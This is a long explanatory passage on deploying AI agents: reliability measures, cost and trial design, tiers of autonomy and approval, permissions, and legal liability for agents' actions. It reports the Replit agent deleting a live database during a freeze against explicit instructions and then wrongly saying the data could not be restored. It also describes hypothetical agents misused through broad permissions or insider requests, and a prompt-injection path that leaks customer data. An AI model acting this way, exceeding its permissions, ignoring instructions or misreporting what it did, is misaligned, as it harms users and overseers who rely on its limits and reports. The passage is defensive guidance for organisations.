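The case for an agent is much stronger when a task needs tools and writing a workflow for it would be impractical. On MedAgentBench, which requires access to patient records, the agent scored 69% and the prompt scored zero. The workflow scored 87%, because those tasks are regular enough to program. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operated ordinary desktop software on 50 varied tasks and completed about 87% of them per attempt. The experiment didn't include a workflow, but writing a separate program for each of 50 one-off tasks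 would usually take longer than doing them by hand. The same is true of the multi-hour research tasks that OpenAI gives its agents. In such work, the alternative to the agent is a person, so a test should compare the two.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score can hide a lot of inconsistency. A widely repeated statistic is that agents with a 60% success rate are consistent only 25% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute it to Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which cites τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created at the company Sierra. In the original experiment, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but just under 25% of them on all eight attempts. The later papers omit the number of attempts, without which the 25% means little, and GPT-4o is now long out of date.

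Researchers use two measures here, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets side by side:

- **pass@k** is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts. It suits work where someone can cheaply recognise the good attempt, such as code that has to pass a test.
- **pass^k** is the share that it completes on every one of *k* attempts. It suits work where each attempt takes effect, such as paying refunds.

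GPT-4o completed 25% of tasks all eight times. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, it would have done so on only about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸). If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, the figure would have been 61%. The actual figure lies between these because some tasks were reliably easy, some were reliably hard, and on many the outcome was partly luck.

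Newer agents can be much steadier. In one set of five runs, GPT-6 Astra completed 40 of its 50 desktop tasks every time and five of them never, so the outcome varied on only the other five. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed only about half the tasks every time. This consistency helps an organisation because it can find out which tasks the agent fails and give those to people.

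Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose substantially, but consistency across repeated runs stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two runs of the same workflow. A buyer who saw only one of those runs would have badly misjudged the model.

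An agent's overall score can look stable even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, each agent's total moved by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while its result on a single task moved by an average of 6.9 to 13.2 points. These changes cancel out across many tasks, but a customer with only one case can still get a bad result.

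An agent also has to handle different cases of the same type of task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured how often agents correctly completed all of ten different cases of one task type. The rate was 69.4% for placing catalogue requests and 55% for creating forms, where the instructions specified exactly what to enter. It was zero for every category in which the agent had to read or compute a displayed value.

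### How errors build up over twenty steps

The earlier figure of 67% for a run of 20 steps that are each 98% reliable (0.98²⁰) assumes that the steps fail independently. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, make the same assumption when they multiply the reliabilities of the steps in a sequence. Now suppose that a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors. The chance that an error survives a given step falls from 2% to 0.4%:

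0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92

Without the checks, every step would have to be 99.6% reliable to achieve the same result. Adding a check is often easier than improving an agent that much.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose nine in ten invoices are clean scans, on which each step is 99.5% reliable, and the tenth is blurred, on which each step is only 84.5% reliable. The average step is still 98% reliable, but about 82% of runs now finish correctly instead of 67%, because the errors are concentrated in the same few invoices. The company can raise that share further by sending blurred scans to a clerk.

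Clustered errors are more dangerous when the agent and its checks fail on the same inputs. A model that checks its own reading of the amount on a blurred invoice may misread the same digit twice. A check that caught 80% of errors on clean scans could catch far fewer on blurred ones. Code that compares the amount with the purchase order doesn't have this weakness.

The calculation also treats every uncorrected error as fatal, although agents can often recover. In Gupta's experiments with older models, simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 deliberately introduced faults, such as timeouts. But a timeout produces an error message. An agent that enters a plausible but wrong amount gets none, so it probably recovers from such mistakes much less often.

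### What a case costs

An agent may resolve more cases than a workflow and also make more mistakes. A simple formula puts both on the same scale:

**cost per case = running cost + (escalation rate × handling cost) + (uncaught error rate × cost of an error)**

The escalation rate is the share of cases that the system passes to staff, and the handling cost is the cost of staff time per escalated case. Uncaught errors are those that take effect before anyone notices. The figures below are invented.

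| | Running cost | Escalated, at $12 each | Uncaught errors | Cost per case if an error costs *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | $0.10 | 30% | 0.5% | $3.70 + 0.005*E* |
| Agent | $0.60 | 10% | 2% | $1.80 + 0.02*E* |

Before counting the cost of errors, the agent is $1.90 cheaper per case than the workflow, because it passes fewer cases to staff. But its rate of uncaught errors is 1.5 percentage points higher. The two options therefore cost the same when a typical uncaught error costs about $127 ($1.90 / 0.015). If a typical error costs $50, the agent is cheaper, at $2.80 per case against $3.95. If it costs $500, the workflow is cheaper, at $6.20 against $11.80.

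The same formula applies to the current human process if every case is treated as "escalated". If staff make uncaught errors in 1% of cases, they cost $12 + 0.01*E* per case. The agent is cheaper than staff until an error costs $1,020, but the workflow is cheaper than staff whatever an error costs. An organisation that compared the agent only with its current process could conclude that the agent saves money at $500 per error, and overlook a workflow that costs about half as much.

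The time people spend checking the agent's work can also change the result. If someone spends two minutes approving each case, at $45 an hour, that adds $1.50 per case. If the reviewer catches no errors, the workflow becomes cheaper once an error costs more than about $27.

The cost of an error is the hardest figure to estimate, because a few disasters can dominate the average. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $30 and the other one costs $100,000, the average is about $130, just enough to favour the workflow. The agent would make the $100,000 error only about once in 50,000 cases. An ordinary trial would not reveal it, so somebody has to estimate the probability and cost of such errors separately.

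### Running a trial

A trial needs enough cases to tell the options apart. In 100 cases, an agent with a true error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of making no errors, while a workflow with a rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of making at least one. By the usual statistical standards, telling those rates apart reliably takes nearly 900 cases for each option. A smaller trial can still compare escalation rates and handling times, because escalations are much more common than errors and every case has a handling time.

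Repeating the same cases is only a partial substitute for more of them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

variance of the average = (variance between cases + average variance between runs of one case ÷ runs per case) ÷ number of cases

Repeating runs reduces only the error from an agent's varying results on the same case, while adding cases also reduces the error from differences between cases. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and differences between cases account for slightly more than half the variation. Running 100 cases once gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 4 percentage points. Running each of them five times reduces it to 3.2 points, but running 500 different cases once reduces it to 1.8. Repeated runs are still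 the only way to find out whether an agent handles the same case consistently, so a sensible trial uses many cases and repeats some or all of them.

The trial itself could go as follows:

1. Draw the cases at random from recent work, including the odd ones, and set them aside before anyone builds or tunes a system. Milletarì and Kundu point out that no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative set of cases.
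2. Have experienced staff agree on the right outcome for each case, and check their answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.
3. Run the agent, the best workflow and a single tuned prompt on the same cases, using a copy of the live systems so that no real payments go out. Give each option a similar amount of tuning.
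4. Have staff handle the same cases in their usual way, as a baseline. Past decisions are a weaker substitute, since some of them were wrong. The people who grade the outcomes shouldn't know whether a person or a machine produced them.
5. Run the agent on each case five times if the budget allows, as Rabanser and colleagues did, and report how often it succeeds every time as well as on average.
6. Reword some requests and make some tools fail. In Gupta's tests, changes such as rewording and irrelevant details cut an older model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models cope well with technical faults but that many still stumble over rewording.
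7. Judge success by what changed in the systems, such as whether the right customer got the right refund. If a model has to grade the text, use one from a different company and have people check a sample.
8. Grade each error by severity. Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but keep these results out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Severe errors should likewise have their own line in the results.
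9. Time everything that people do, including approvals, corrections and escalated cases, and enter it in the cost formula.
10. Compare the results with limits set before the trial, such as a maximum cost per case and no severe errors. An agent that misses them stays in the pilot or gives way to a simpler option.
11. Keep the cases, and run the trial again whenever the model, the instructions or a connected system changes. Add new cases each time, because developers will have started tuning to the old ones.

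## Deciding what the agent may do without approval

An agent that does well in a trial may still have access to actions too dangerous to leave to it. The online shop's agent can look up orders thousands of times a week with little risk, but if it deletes the wrong customer's record, the shop may never recover the record. An organisation should therefore decide which of an agent's actions need approval, one by one, instead of approving or refusing the whole task. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) likewise advises companies against a simple choice between allowing agents and forbidding them.

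The list of actions has to come from the agent's actual tools and permissions, because a list based on its job description would miss actions like the ticket closures in the Canadian example.

### What makes an action risky

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad the result would be) and likelihood. It lists five factors for each, and access to outside systems counts towards both.

| | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
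|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Tolerance of error | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data, and may store it between sessions |
| | External systems | Uses only internal or test systems | Sends data to other companies, and could leak it or overload their systems |
| | Scope of actions | Reads a database, or has a few set tools | Changes a database, or operates any program on a screen |
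| | Reversibility | Books meetings | Emails outsiders or enters into contracts |
| **Likelihood** | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| | Task complexity | Picks out action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| | Exposure to outsiders | Reads pages that trusted staff maintain | Browses the web |
| | Third-party operation | The organisation built it and can see how it works | A vendor runs it and discloses little |
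| | System complexity | One agent works through steps in order | Several agents make decisions and hand work to each other |

IMDA doesn't weight the factors, and adding up ticks would repeat the problem with Digital NSW's checklist. It is usually better to start with impact, because an organisation can control it more directly than likelihood. A $100 limit on refunds applies whoever writes to the shop, but the chance of a wrong refund depends partly on how many fraudsters try.

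Some risks appear only when harmless actions combine. Reading customers' messages, looking up orders and sending emails are each fairly safe. But a message could contain hidden text telling the agent to email another customer's address to the sender. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called *prompt injection*. IMDA suggests taint tracing, which means mapping the whole system to see where untrusted data can travel. The shop would find a path from a stranger's message to another customer's data and out again by email. It could block that path with code that limits each lookup to the orders of the customer who sent the message.

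### How two companies sort the work

Dayos, which sells agents that automate business software, applied reasoning like IMDA's to its own IT help desk. It replaced a commercial ticketing system with an agent in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work at each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

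| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a fix, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve it. |
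| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. People do the work. |

The third question makes the scheme more useful than an ordinary risk matrix, because an approval step achieves little if the approvers can't judge what they are approving.

The bottom tier may be less safe than it looks, though. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but the impostor may copy confidential files within minutes, and nobody can undo that. The user's confirmation doesn't help, since the impostor would be the one confirming, and the next audit could be two weeks away. A company that copies this scheme should have code verify the user's identity before any reset. It should also define its tiers carefully, because the difference between an "access request" in tier 1 and a "permission modification"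 in tier 3 isn't obvious.

An agent that handles the 60% of tickets in tier 1 may save much less than 60% of the work. If tickets in the three tiers took staff 5, 40 and 60 minutes, tier 1 would account for only 14% of their time. The case study shows that the scheme is workable, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how safe the scheme is.

The drug company MSD, with 75,000 employees, has many proposed agents to assess. It uses five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent can do, what data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. The levels determine how much scrutiny a proposal gets:

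- Lower levels go through a quick, lightweight process.
- Middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment.
- Higher levels also require a review of how the agent fits into the company's systems, and testing where appropriate.

MSD is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they happen. It won't enable the highest levels until that software is in place, because it does not consider monitoring enough for them. It also confines agents that come with a vendor's product to that product by default, since vendors may not have tested them across other companies' systems.

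This arrangement keeps a simple search assistant from waiting in the same queue as an agent that changes clinical documents. It also gives project teams a reason to understate what their agents can do. Reviewers can guard against that by determining the level themselves from the agent's permissions.

### Published scales of autonomy

Several published scales resemble MSD's. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, has levels 0 to 4. A level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, a closed test environment, without sensitive data. At level 1 the agent retrieves and summarises information, at level 2 it prepares actions for a person to approve, and at level 3 it carries out limited actions on its own. Level 4 covers approved workflows with continuous monitoring, automatic policy checks and periodic reviews. *CAGE-1* advises most companies to begin with levels 1 and 2.

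*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* also numbers its levels from 0 to 4, but they are observe, draft, prepare, carry out reversible or low-risk actions, and run high-impact workflows. At the top level, the company must explicitly accept the risk. IMDA, which cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), instead describes what the person does, from approving every action to only observing.

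The same level number can mean different things on different scales. A level 1 agent only retrieves and summarises on one scale, but drafts recommendations on another. Canada's fourth level involves starting work unprompted, not taking on higher stakes. On all three numbered scales, however, a person approves actions at level 2 and the agent can act alone at level 3, so the move from level 2 to level 3 is the one to examine most closely. Giving each action a level also makes more sense than giving one to the whole agent. The shop's agent might be at level 3 for small refunds and level 2 for large ones.

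### A rule for sorting actions

The Government of Canada tells departments to include a confirmation step whenever an agent changes something, such as by sending, publishing, spending or updating records. It makes an exception only if the expected impact is demonstrably low and someone can trivially reverse the action. Combining that test with Dayos's question about whether people can realistically review the work gives a plain rule:

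- An action can **run freely** if even a series of mistakes would cost little, and someone would find and correct them before they did lasting harm.
- It **needs approval** if mistakes could cost more than that, but a qualified person can check each proposal properly before it takes effect.
- It **stays with people** if mistakes could cost more than that and nobody could reliably catch them in time. The same applies if a single missed mistake would be a disaster, or if law or policy reserves the decision for a person.

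Applied to the shop's agent, the rule might give these results:

| Action | Worst likely result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order of the customer who is writing | Very little, if code hides other customers' orders | Runs freely |
| Send a delivery update in which code fills in the date | A confused customer | Runs freely |
| Refund up to $100 per order | A loss of $100, repeated many times | Runs freely up to $2,000 a day |
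| Refund more than $100 | Loss of the full amount | Needs approval |
| Reply to a customer who reports an injury | A careless admission that matters in court | Needs approval from trained staff |
| Permanently delete a customer's record | Loss of data for good | Stays with people |
| Raise its own refund limit | Unlimited losses | Stays with people |

Letting the agent send delivery updates without approval departs from the Canadian test, since nobody can take back an email. IMDA also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. But requiring approval for every routine message would remove most of the agent's benefit, and here the template limits the damage to a wrong date.

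Small refunds need a daily limit on their total as well as a limit per order. Without the daily limit, a fault could cause the agent to issue a thousand wrong $100 refunds overnight, losing $100,000. If the limit applied to each payment instead of each order, the agent could get around it by splitting a $400 refund into four $100 payments.

A rough calculation can help set the threshold for requiring approval. Suppose an approval takes $1.50 of staff time, 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. An approval then prevents a loss in 1.6% of cases, so it pays for itself on refunds above about $94 ($1.50 / 0.016). If tired reviewers catch only 40%, the threshold rises to about $188, so it matters a good deal whether they read what they approve. This method is suited to ordinary mistakes and shouldn't be used for rare disasters.

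The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An instruction to "ask a person about anything unusual" breaks this rule because it leaves the agent to decide what is unusual, and an agent that has misunderstood a case may not recognise it as unusual.

An approval can also cover more than the reviewer realised. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent sells and uses internally, can read files freely but needs approval to change them. That approval lasts for one session, but approval to run a type of command can be permanent. A developer might approve a command that fetches a web page, and the agent might later try to run a similar one with a second, unwanted command attached. CodeBuddy therefore checks for suspicious additions and asks again if it finds one, even if the developer approved the original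 pattern.

### Bounded autonomy and recoverability

Canada's guide adds two principles for agents to the government's existing ones for generative AI. One is *bounded autonomy*, which means running an agent within tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope. Where possible, departments should let the agent only view and draft, and should add the ability to send or change things only for the step that needs it. Users should see a label such as "draft only" and a short list of what the agent can and cannot do.

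*Recoverability* means people can pause or stop the agent and quickly return everything to a safe state. The agent's actions go into a log it cannot change, and the stop mechanism is separate from the agent. Where an action cannot be fully undone, the guide suggests previews, approvals and ways to withdraw or correct the result. It also calls for a legal review of whether an agent is appropriate in such cases. Departments should assume that someone may eventually compromise the agent, its tools or its passwords.

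Bounded autonomy makes harmful actions less likely, and recoverability limits the damage from those that still happen. The guide's second version of the ticketing example shows, perhaps unintentionally, why an agency needs both. This time the agent runs in a draft-only mode that is meant to stop it from changing a ticket's status, but during a surge it triggers closures anyway. Staff recover because an alert goes off, they have a stop button, and they have already tested the step for reopening tickets. The draft-only mode evidently didn't block every way of closing a ticket, which is a common problem when one program's action triggers another's.

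An organisation can measure recoverability before launch. The guide suggests recording the time to pause the agent, the time to fix the problem and the number of cases affected. If the shop's agent can send 200 emails a minute and a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, 2,000 customers could receive a wrong message. Limiting the agent to five emails a minute would cut that to 50. Holding each email in an outbox for 15 minutes would give the supervisor time to cancel all of them.

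### Why permissions are stronger than instructions

An organisation can forbid an action by writing "never delete customer records" in the agent's prompt, or by giving the agent a database login that cannot delete anything. The model processes the prompt alongside the task, the customer's messages and the results of earlier steps, and usually follows it, but is not guaranteed to. With the restricted login, the database rejects any deletion request, whatever led the model to produce it. IMDA therefore prefers limits enforced in code, and warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits in a prompt.

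In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it manually.

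When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies described panicking at empty query results. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. SaaStr offers a simpler and more useful explanation, that the biggest problem was the agent's direct access to the live database while it was still developing the app. The freeze was only an instruction and did not change that access.

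Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post quoted by NDTV, he announced automatic separation of the development and live databases "to prevent this categorically". The company also improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes the app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, carry over to the live one. A user who publishes without checking these changes could therefore still delete live data.

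Permissions help only if they are narrow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To save trouble, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off alarms, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

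A stricter prompt would not have stopped this attacker. The organisation could have prevented most of the damage by letting the agent read contracts and draft changes but not approve payments. It could also have checked permissions at every request and limited what the minor tool could ask for.

Permissions should also depend on who is asking. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes the logs because it has the necessary access, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

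Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies these ideas to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details never reach the model, so an attacker cannot extract them from it. The agent could still make a mistake within the credential's limits, such as accepting an ineligible expense claim, but it cannot transfer more than the month's ceiling.

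Prompts remain useful for things that code can't easily define, such as rudeness. Because prompts are a weaker kind of limit, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review wherever an organisation has to rely on them.

### Widening permissions in stages

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and tested a safe route to approved tools. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. Widening one thing at a time, whether users, tools or systems, makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong.

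The shop could have its agent draft refunds for a month, then submit them for approval, then pay those under $25 by itself, and only later raise the limit to $100. At each stage, the shop needs enough cases to justify moving to the next. If careful reviewers find no errors in 300 refunds, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the reviewers approved refunds without checking them, the 300 cases are not evidence of a low error rate, so someone should recheck a sample. A good record alone should not exempt permanent deletion from approval, because a trial can easily miss rare disasters.

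Narrowing an agent's permissions should be faster than widening them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cutting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand its scope or roll it back. Software can safely remove a permission in seconds, but a person with authority to accept the added risk should decide whether to restore it. The official guidance suggests two groups of triggers for changing permissions.

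Some should stop the agent or return it to approval at once:

- It attempts a forbidden action, or repeats the same tool call unusually often.
- It reaches a system outside its work.
- The approval system fails or the human supervisors are unreachable.
- Its accountable owner leaves without a replacement.

Others should prompt a review before the agent continues with its existing freedom:

- The provider updates the model, or developers change a tool or data source.
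- The agent starts receiving a different kind of case.
- Its accuracy declines, or staff begin treating its suggestions as decisions.
- The relevant law or policy changes.

IMDA would give small prompt changes a lighter review and reserve the full process for changes such as a new model or more autonomy. That is sensible for changes in wording, but a one-line change can also remove an important instruction, which is another reason to keep the important limits out of prompts.

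### How much autonomy is acceptable

The official guidance and outside researchers disagree about how much an agent should be allowed to do without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because security practices, testing methods and standards are still immature. Until these improve, they argue, organisations should put containing risk ahead of efficiency.

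Many organisations have already gone further and given agents sensitive tasks. The agencies note in their introduction that agents increasingly support mission-critical work and operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Terminal 3's agent handles payroll. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, based on their tax filings and property documents. The recruitment software company X0PA supplies agents that evaluate job candidates.

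The same organisations are much more cautious about letting agents take individual actions alone. Bank of Singapore's agents start only when a set workflow calls them, and people review the memos and make every decision. X0PA's customers leave shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. So the agencies' advice no longer describes which tasks organisations give to agents, but it is still a fairly good rule for which actions an agent may take without approval. The agencies come close to this reading when they recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only trivial work.

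Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues' *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes a position that applies to developers as well as deployers. How far current practice conflicts with it depends on what counts as fully autonomous. Dayos's agent closes 60% of tickets without an engineer, but it cannot touch security settings and people audit its work, so it is autonomous for some actions and not for others. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, comes closer to full autonomy. It runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions and gives them as much information as possible. But it put tighter controls on its first agent for outsiders. For example, employees vet messages before the agent receives them. A ban on agents with no limits and no human control would disrupt few of the organisations in IMDA's case studies. But those companies volunteered their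 examples for a government guide to good practice, so less careful ones are probably missing.

IMDA says continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. If a help desk with Dayos's mix of tickets received 1,000 a day and a person spent two minutes approving each one, the approvals would take 33 hours of work a day. Approving only the 300 in tier 2 would take ten hours. GovTech has reduced approvals by letting developers run agents in sandboxes, where the agents can execute some commands without asking. Stability Solutions expects to stop vetting messages as its public agent becomes safer.

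Bobbi, an enquiry agent used by police forces in the United Kingdom, resolved 82% of queries without an officer in its first week, according to figures from the forces and their supplier in Hindustan Times' *Agentic AI gets a rules framework*. The figure doesn't show how many answers were correct. Even in a field as sensitive as policing, answering common questions is mostly low-risk work, and having an officer approve every answer about opening hours would make little sense.

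An action that is impractical to check may still be unsafe. If an agent proposes 5,000 contract changes a day and the legal team can read only 50, the organisation can limit the agent to 50 a day, restrict it to changes that code can verify, or leave the work with people. IMDA recommends keeping human approval for serious or irreversible actions and using automated monitoring for the rest.

The hardest cases are actions that are consequential, frequent and urgent, such as blocking a suspicious bank payment. Waiting for approval could let the money disappear, but a wrong block could leave someone unable to pay their rent. A bank might let the agent hold a payment for an hour while a person checks it, because a short delay is easier to put right than either outcome. Where no such temporary step exists, the cautious and permissive positions lead to different decisions. Singapore's position may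 also change, since in October 2026 its government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses and reviewing its frameworks as agents became more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

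## Whom the law holds answerable for an agent's actions

The law decides who is liable for an agent's actions, even if the organisation has chosen an accountable owner for the agent. In most legal systems, an AI agent is not a *legal person*, meaning an entity, such as a human or a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer therefore has to claim against the shop, or possibly the company that supplied the agent.

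The word "agent" is a little misleading. In law it usually means a person with authority to act for someone else, such as an estate agent, who can be personally liable for lying to a buyer. An AI agent only exercises somebody else's rights. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) explains that when an AI agent uses a customer's account to book a flight, its authority comes from the account holder.

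Even when the law treats an agent's action as that of the shop that deployed it, the shop is not always liable. A customer who sues for negligence has to show that the shop failed to take reasonable care. But if the agent mistakenly agrees to sell a kettle for $20, the shop may have to honour that price even if it took reasonable care, unless the customer should have realised the price was a mistake.

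Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, notes that different people may design, own and operate the parts of an agent, and none of them directly determines its behaviour. Burgess still places ultimate responsibility on the agent's owner, because the agent's software, not the model, determines whether the agent acts on the model's reply. This argument is about causes rather than current law, but the best-known ruling so far is consistent with it.

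### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

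In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

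Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

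The ruling is well known, but courts need not follow it because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it did not produce. A company that could show careful testing, or a clear and fair contract term, might do better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had focused on people's liability for pre-programmed tools. The reasoning extends easily to agents, because a shop that gives software the power to pay refunds is at least as responsible for it as an airline that lets software answer questions.

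### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since barred such arguments by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

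The ban is narrow. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If the shop's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the stranger already had the address or that a vendor was mostly to blame because its update was faulty.

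Foreseeability may cause more trouble. A defendant who cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously may make the similar argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Courts will have to decide how far that argument can go. It should be weaker for a company that chose an agent because the agent picks its own steps, since the company had reason to expect that some of those steps would be bad.

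The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had succeeded by blaming the AI, so the law mainly blocks a defence before anyone wins with it. The committee's example of a failed attempt was *Moffatt*. It quoted a BBC report in which the airline calls the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text largely addresses this concern by still allowing evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

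### The EU's duties on providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Its most demanding rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The other main duties divide in a similar way:

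| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Writes them | Follows them and monitors the system's operation |
| **Logs** | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| **Signs of danger** | Investigates and corrects the system | Suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| **Serious incident** | Reports it to the authorities | Immediately informs the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
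| **People affected** | Supplies the information deployers need | Tells workers before using the system at work, and tells people when it makes or assists decisions about them |

According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A company that buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider without writing any code.

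Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the person overseeing an agent to have authority over it, so a junior employee who can watch the agent but not stop it does not meet the requirement. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Fines for breaching Article 26 fall on the deployer and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover; the Act does not make the overseer personally liable.

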